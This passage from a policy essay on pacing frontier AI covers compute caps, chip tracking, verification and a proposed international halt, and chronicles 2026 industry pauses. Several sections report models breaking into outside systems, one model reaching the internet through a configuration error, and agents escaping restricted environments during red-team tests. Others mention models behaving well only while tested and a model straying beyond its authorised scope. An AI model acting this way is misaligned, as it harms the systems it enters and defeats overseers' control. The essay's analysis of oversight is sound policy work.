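Those factories depend on a few suppliers of memory and of the machines that print the circuits. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) regards this concentration as an asset that governments should protect. (He works at the research institute MIRI and is not Matthew Barnett of Mechanize.) New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so a country outside the current supply chain would struggle to replace that chain.

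Governments could track new chips much more easily than they could find the ones already sold, but tracking would have to be very thorough. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, reached the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. If one in a thousand of the shipped TPUs went missing, and each H100's worth performed 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in practice, the missing chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days.

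Most AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a model but only a few to run a copy, so governments can restrict training far more easily than use. Barnett suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power remotely, so that the chips stay where inspectors can find them.

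A compute threshold turns control over chips into a rule developers can follow. They can calculate in advance how much computation a training run will use, and an inspector can check their figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger, and a limit on pre-training does not cover the gains developers now make after it.

Licences are more flexible, because a regulator can ask for tests and safeguards as well as counting operations. Nobody can yet prove that an advanced model is safe, especially if it might behave well only while people are testing it, so a licence that required proof would amount to an indefinite ban. Developers could satisfy a licence that required particular tests, but passing them would not prove the model safe.

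Governments have less influence through funding, since private investors pay for most frontier AI. Those investors are building data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. A credible long-term limit would give them a reason to invest elsewhere, so funding would probably reinforce other controls rather than replace them.

Liability makes harm expensive for whoever causes it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) suggest in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, that fear of being sued could stop employers from letting AI work unsupervised. They also think strict copyright rulings could deprive developers of training data. Both would slow AI somewhat, but courts usually act after the harm, and no company could pay for the worst kinds of catastrophe.

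### A proposed halt

Scher, Abecassis and two of their colleagues at MIRI, including Peter Barnett, combine several of these controls in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe before building it. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

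Under the 2025 proposal, anyone could train a model using less than 10²² FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and larger ones would be illegal. The upper limit is less than a hundredth of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025 and about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

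Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

The coalition would also ban research that made general-purpose models more capable or helped people evade monitoring. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest someone had continued the research in secret. Narrow systems, such as those in self-driving cars, would remain legal.

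Countries that stayed outside the coalition would face export controls and sanctions. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition might try to disrupt the project. Peter Barnett accepts that in extreme cases this might mean military force, so the plan carries a risk of war.

The proposal has no expiry date. Possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a research field with years of success in aligning AI, agreement among experts that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions are sensible but vague enough that the halt could become permanent.

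Scher and colleagues admit that the halt would mean going without useful AI, giving up the American lead and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. They also admit that neither government is worried enough to accept it, so they propose starting with transparency and building up in stages. They don't think a halt by one country would be enough. By their estimate, a pause by the United States would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries without the rest of the world might gain a couple of years.

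### Why a fixed cap weakens

The ban on research is the most controversial part of the plan, and its purpose is to protect the cap. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same result from less computation. If they need g times less each year, then after t years a cap of K permits what would once have taken

K × gᵗ

Suppose a government sets a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year. After five years, the same cap allows models that would originally have needed 3⁵, or 243, times as much computing power, which is about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

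The figure of 3 is close to the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3 times a year, based on the falling price of running open models.

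A newer estimate from Epoch is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of 38 tests on a single scale and compared each model's score with the computation used to train it. They estimated that efficiency improves by a factor of about 6 a year, with a range of 1 to 50. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger training runs, they had to estimate how much extra computation alone improves a model, and they had enough data to do this for only three families of models.

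| Yearly improvement | Basis | What a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP permits after five years, in the original terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (none) | Low end of the 2025 range | 10²⁵ |
| 3× | Roughly the 2024 estimate | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 6× | Central 2025 estimate | 7.8 × 10²⁸ |
| 50× | High end of the 2025 range | 3.1 × 10³³ |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the yearly rate at 16 to 60 times. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that the result depends on a few models. The commenter argued that their developers had made up for poor algorithms with enormous amounts of computing power, so later models could match them with much less, without any great advance.

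A regulator could lower the cap every year, but with estimates this far apart it couldn't set the schedule in advance. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall as well. At a rate of 3 times a year, the limit of 16 H100s in Scher's plan would have to drop to a single H100 after two and a half years, and the rules would eventually cover ordinary home computers.

All these calculations assume that algorithms would improve as fast under a cap as without one, but there is some evidence that they wouldn't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. The well-known improvements they tested on small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other improvements from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

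They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at several scales. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one, so its advantage grew with the amount of computation. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training computation for a notable model in 2023 but far below the largest. At that scale they could explain an efficiency gain of about 3,400-fold, most of it from two changes that help far more in large training runs than in small ones.

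Gundlach and colleagues think that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in ten years at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount of compute by current standards. If progress under a cap were that slow, five years would raise the effective limit from 10²⁵ FLOP to only about 4.5 × 10²⁵. But a cap of 10²⁵ would allow experiments much larger than 10¹⁶, so the effective limit would probably rise faster. The team's experiments at MIT also used very small models and left out recent methods such as reinforcement learning. Still, they give good reason to think that a cap would slow the research that undermines it, because some improvements are hard to discover without very large training runs.

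A sudden advance would be harder to deal with. In the 2024 estimate, the transformer alone accounts for a 7-fold gain, or about two years' progress at once, so a regulator watching the average rate would have had little warning.

### What inspectors would have to find

To trust an agreement like Scher's, each side would need to detect several kinds of cheating:

- chips that somebody bought or smuggled before the agreement, including any in military data centres
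- new chips that leave a factory without appearing in the records
- a forbidden training run that an operator passes off as ordinary use of a model
- a large run that somebody has split among many small clusters, each of them legal
- secret research, whether by a company or a government
- hidden copies of a dangerous model

Engineers have designed ways for chips to report their location and for monitors to tell whether chips are training a model or running one. These methods are at an early stage, and nobody has tested them against a government determined to defeat them, so inspectors would need regular physical access to the chips at first. If inspections also failed, countries could switch off their chips and let rivals check that the chips had no electricity. This would be the simplest arrangement to verify, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

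Nobody knows how to verify that a model no longer exists. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and developers make many copies during training. A government could delete every copy and still be unable to convince its rival. It is much easier to verify that nobody trains a dangerous model in the first place.

The two governments would also have to admit each other's inspectors. Relying on promises is risky, since the Soviet Union ran a secret programme under the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. But inspection was also one reason the Baruch Plan failed. The missile inspections of the 1980s and 1990s are a better precedent because the superpowers accepted them while they still distrusted each other, although missiles are easier to count than training runs.

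### How governments could lose the option

Barnett asks whether governments could halt AI later, without calling on them to halt it now. He lists 15 developments that would make a later halt harder. He thinks governments could reverse four of them, would struggle to reverse six, and could hardly reverse the other five at all.

Most of the reversible obstacles to controlling the pace of AI development are political. A government that refuses inspections may change its mind, and AI companies may lose some of their influence. The wide spread of chips and society's dependence on AI would be difficult to undo. Better algorithms and new methods are almost impossible to take back, and so is a catastrophically dangerous model once somebody has trained it. A model that could do AI research by itself would be especially hard to contain, because its owner could keep improving algorithms without another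 large training run.

Barnett thinks nobody will be able to recognise the point of no return as it approaches. He therefore wants governments to act early by tracking chips, paying for research on monitoring, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and talking to rival governments. Someone could argue at any date for acting before the danger is visible, so that argument is a poor reason for drastic measures. It is a better reason for the measures Barnett proposes because they are fairly cheap and would be useful even to a government that only wanted to enforce safety tests.

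### The race objection

Even perfect tools can't hold AI development to a chosen pace if governments would rather race. In Grace's game, described earlier, fear of disaster can change a player's best choice. A slightly different game shows how much each side has to trust the other.

Suppose two countries each choose whether to keep to a limit on AI. If both keep to it, each gains 3 units. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If both race, each gains 1. Now suppose any racing brings a 60% chance of losing control of AI, which would reduce each country's result by 10 units. The table shows one country's average result, using these invented numbers.

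| Chance of losing control | Your choice | Rival keeps the limit | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Keep the limit | 3 | 0 |
| 0% | Race | 5 | 1 |
| 60% | Keep the limit | 3 | −6 |
| 60% | Race | −1 | −5 |

If there is no danger of losing control, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the chance of losing control is 60%, it does better by matching its rival, whether the rival keeps the limit or races, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to keep the limit. With these numbers, a 20% chance that the rival will keep the limit is enough to justify keeping it. If the chance of losing control were 30%, the country would need to be at least 50% confident in its rival. If the chance of losing control were below 20%, the country would do better by racing even if it were certain the rival would keep the limit.

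Good verification therefore matters most when both governments are moderately worried. Very frightened governments can accept imperfect inspections, and unworried ones will race however good the inspections are. The hardest case is when only one government is afraid. The other will race, and in this game the frightened government then does slightly better by racing too.

As in Grace's game, that last result assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If competition made both sides careless and raised the chance of losing control by more than ten percentage points, the frightened country would do better to hold back even if its rival did not. Either way, persuading a rival that the danger is real may help as much as adding another team of inspectors.

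### Police state or ordinary regulation

Critics of a long pause say it would eventually require a global police state. Erdil and Besiroglu, who later co-founded Mechanize, make a careful version of the argument. A human brain learns from far less data and energy than today's models need, so in principle people could one day train a machine of similar ability very cheaply. Advances in chips and algorithms are already making training cheaper, and as the price falls, governments would have to watch more and more people to enforce a ban.

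Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote AI Impacts' study of nuclear power, thinks ordinary regulation could be enough. He argues that America built almost no new reactors for decades after 1978 because regulators made them too expensive, without the war or dictatorship that someone at the time might have expected, and that progress continued in other industries. He also observes that innovation tends to happen in a few cities and rarely moves abroad when regulation suppresses it. In a long pause, money and talent would go to other industries, and algorithms would improve much more slowly.

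The nuclear example is weaker than Heninger suggests, because American utilities were cancelling reactors for lack of demand and could burn coal instead. Demand for AI is growing, and AI has no such substitute. Heninger accepts that researchers can also move AI work across borders more easily than most kinds of innovation. But his point about algorithms fits the MIT experiments, and the police-state argument depends on algorithms that keep improving during the pause.

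The disagreement is partly about time. Heninger's evidence concerns pauses of around fifty years, and he admits that history offers little evidence about a pause of a thousand. While dangerous training still needs thousands of chips, inspectors can concentrate on factories, data centres and a limited number of specialists. Scher and colleagues would have governments track and question these specialists. That would be oppressive for them, but much less intrusive than watching everyone. If a home computer became powerful enough for dangerous training, ordinary regulation would fail. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

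Erdil and Besiroglu concluded in 2023 that regulation might delay AI's economic effects but probably wouldn't hold them back for several decades. They expected AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been patchy, more than the regulation of nuclear power, because AI could bring so much wealth and military strength. They also cited England's attempt to keep its industrial machinery to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out both, and the government gave up. The example is a useful warning about export controls on chips but weaker evidence about whether countries would restrain a technology, because England was using the machines itself and nobody was asking other countries to give them up out of shared fear.

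Some developments since 2023 strengthen their conclusion. They relied on studies of image recognition in which efficiency doubled every 9 or 16 months, and newer central estimates for language models show faster doubling. They thought governments could police training runs above about 10²⁷ FLOP for some time, but Scher and colleagues now want a ban starting a thousand times lower. Other developments weaken their conclusion. The MIT experiments suggest that a cap would also slow algorithmic progress, the public is more worried, and governments have detailed proposals to work from. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is still fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation and more so about international agreement, but accepts that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

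Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether regulation could keep economic growth near its historical rate for decades. A delay of five or ten years would be much easier to achieve, and they didn't rule it out. By many of the calculations in the previous section, a delay that long would also be worthwhile.

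## Attempts to pace AI development from 2023 to 2026

The first prominent call to slow AI came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading developer stopped, no government imposed a moratorium, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, within months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company wasn't yet training GPT-5, but OpenAI was following its own schedule, so his statement isn't evidence that the letter worked.

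Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants to slow AI but still thinks the idea "made little sense" in 2023. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about safety research, but governments could also have used a six-month pause to start tracking chips or drafting laws, neither of which depends much on how capable the models are.

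By 2026, the best-known promise to pause AI development was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy therefore lifts the commitment in a close race, when a company is most tempted to skimp on safeguards.

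However, the promise was a poor predictor of what Anthropic did. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of the company, cites a later post in which Amodei said Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. The company gave up sales and publicity, but it may still have used the model itself.

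### Pauses after accidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Afterwards, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI first halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restarted them one at a time under new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued throughout.

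Some of the new controls may slow OpenAI for longer than the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

On 7 August, OpenAI gave another reason to slow down when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards for such a model, so the company slowed Astra's development and postponed its release. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily. By 1 September, according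 to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company believed that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It began releasing the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement.

Astra's delay is better evidence of deliberate pacing than the two-week pause, because it came from a rule that OpenAI had written in advance, and a measured capability triggered that rule. However, the rule set no minimum delay and let OpenAI proceed as soon as it judged its safeguards good enough.

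Anthropic also cut back some of its work that summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from the end of August, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause was broader but shorter. On 20 September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI described these events on 23 October. The Straits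 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead by late November. Customers therefore missed one version and waited perhaps a month or two for the next.

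These episodes show that a leading developer can stop its most valuable training within days and survive commercially. But a developer that pauses after an accident, like an airline that grounds its aircraft after a crash, is trying to find the fault and resume, not choosing how fast the technology should develop. Its rivals also continue in the meantime. A chosen pace for the industry would have to bind several companies at once, including those that had suffered no accident, and last while their models appeared to be working well.

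In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) thought that the frontier seemed "sort of paused" for a few weeks in August. He compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He admitted that the comparison isn't perfect, because the companies had no formal agreement preventing any of them from overtaking.

### Calls for a common pace

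Many people inside the companies wanted more than separate pauses. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a one-sentence statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the statement asked the American government to support international work on technical methods and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier". Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it.

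Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the workers who signed the letter wanted the tools to slow AI in case that ever became necessary. They were not asking for a slowdown. OpenAI's statement of support placed the need for one "at some point in the future". The letter was easy to sign because it committed nobody to stop anything. It may still prove more useful than the 2023 letter, because a pause that nobody can verify is unlikely to last.

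Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one at OpenAI, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He wanted developers to improve their models more slowly, but not stop. He thought even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment.

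His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Some banks already work alongside embedded supervisors in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
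- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote that Amodei was right and, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports, reshared his own 2023 warning. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited his company's decision to delay its own model. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a different approach in July, a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry, and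 other AI leaders had endorsed it.

Inspection was therefore the measure the executives came closest to agreeing on. Altman and Musk supported slowing down in principle, but neither specified how much AI development should slow or what he would give up if his rivals did the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had compared the companies' position in July to a prisoner's dilemma, in which any company that slows down alone loses ground.

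### What governments agreed to

Only a government could make the second step binding, and President Donald Trump didn't want to. On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and has no legal force. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but sets no limit on training or on the pace of progress. Trump had said a few days before the signing that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press article *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

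The third step also began in a small way. On 25 September, after Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. Neither government agreed to reduce AI training. The channel could still help each government recognise the other's accident as an accident, and people who have worked together on incidents may find it easier to negotiate limits later.

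Amodei's position does not fit easily with the theory of the single dial. He opened the essay by hoping AI would cure most major diseases and speed up economic growth, then asked people to slow the same technology. Altman and Musk agreed with him without turning against technology in general. But these are a few men who understand AI in unusual detail, and the president was still talking about brakes and stifling.

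### A delay without an accident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment before it trained anything more powerful, and it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied in January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also repeated that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

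Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pre-training its next model is the clearest example so far of a leading developer choosing to train a model later. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. Smaller research projects continued, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost time.

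Tech Trenches dismissed the delay because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could check when pre-training began. Anthropic had also mentioned the delay in October, as a risk to investors, in the documents for its stock market listing. That is a reason to believe the delay is real, since a false statement in those documents could have legal consequences. But they don't show whether Anthropic could have been ready in November anyway. Independent evaluators inside the company could settle that if they were free to publish their findings, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

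The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But funds that follow a share index had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Customers hadn't lost anything yet either, because Anthropic had released new models three weeks earlier.

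Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it can use it for safety and security research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend, so that people have time to study each model before using it to build the next one.

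Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days and uses each one to help build the next. Each model could help for 106 days with a 14-day wait but only 45 days with a 75-day wait, although the company could use older models in the meantime. The longer wait could slow progress considerably if new models speed up research much more than old ones do, but hardly at all if they don't. Somebody would also have to decide whether a given project counted as safety research.

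Amodei also proposes legislation requiring risk assessments before both training and release, testing, and embedded evaluators. Under his proposals, the authorities could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards hadn't kept up with its abilities. Such a law would resemble the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, because the regulator would let companies go faster as the evidence of safety improved.

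### A number to agree on

A common limit requires a common measure, and in November Pachocki proposed one. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, describes it as a possible basis for coordinating a slowdown. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

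exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor such models well enough.

Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's perplexity scores as about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. Perplexity normally can't be below 1, so these figures are presumably on a related scale, such as its logarithm. The trend would still be useful, because pre-training directly aims to improve prediction and the score can still measure progress after models have mastered the ordinary tests.

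But Pachocki conceded that reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity, so a limit on perplexity would miss those gains, just as a limit on pre-training compute would. Companies would also need to score their models on the same text and let somebody check the results. Pachocki did not name a threshold, and no company is bound by one.

### Whether America could slow down alone

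Some of Amodei's critics think he is asking for far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter. The group therefore wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would want America to resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

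ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that America has more room to slow down than people think. It estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies closely. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already tested, so they would slow down somewhat if American companies did. If that is right, Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months for an American pause is too low.

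The two arguments are compatible. A lead of a year or so leaves room for a six-week delay or a 90-day waiting period, but not for the many years Lifland thinks are necessary. ChinaTalk also distinguishes between holding back a finished model, which might even preserve the American lead, and slowing the growth of capabilities. Only the second counts as pacing, so Anthropic's delay of Mythos and OpenAI's cancelled release did little to pace AI.

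### What the pauses did to the trend

| Date | Who acted | What slowed | Trigger | Duration | What enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute and signatories | Nothing | Fear of an uncontrolled race | Six months requested | Nothing |
| February–June 2026 | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | The company's own judgement | About four months | Own decision |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models for release | Break-in by its agents, and early signs of Astra's abilities | Two weeks | Own decision |
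| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | Own decision |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Break-ins by its models | Several weeks for the training environments | Own decision |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Some development of Astra, and its release | Possible critical cyber capability | Just under four weeks | Its own published framework |
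| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A model reached the internet | 11 days | Own decision |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Replaced by late November | Own decision |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | A higher safety standard | At least six weeks | Own decision |

Every company in the table could have ended its pause at any time, because no law, treaty or agreement with a rival required it. Fear of new laws, lawsuits or bad publicity may still have influenced the companies' decisions.

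The pauses had no visible effect on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best overall measure of AI progress, which combines many tests into a single score. The best model's score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is, if anything, slightly faster than the trend since September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at about 14 points a year.

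The index was unlikely to register such short pauses. At 15 points a year, a complete halt in progress would leave it about 0.6 points below trend after two weeks and 1.7 points below after six. Epoch's published scores for the same model can differ by 0.4 points between editions. The index also follows the best model from any company, so it does not show one developer's pause if another keeps making progress. The September score came too early to reflect OpenAI's 11-day pause or Anthropic's delay.

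The trend without the pauses is also unknown. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated in the autumn that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that AI itself caused much of the speedup. At that rate, Anthropic would still have advanced about 1.8 times as fast as before if it had stopped all work for six weeks of the year. A steady index could therefore mean that the pauses had no effect, or that they offset a small part of an acceleration.

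A pause of a year or more by every leading developer could delay research on algorithms by more than the length of the pause, or it could build up an overhang that made progress faster afterwards. An 11-day pause at one company is too short for either effect to appear.
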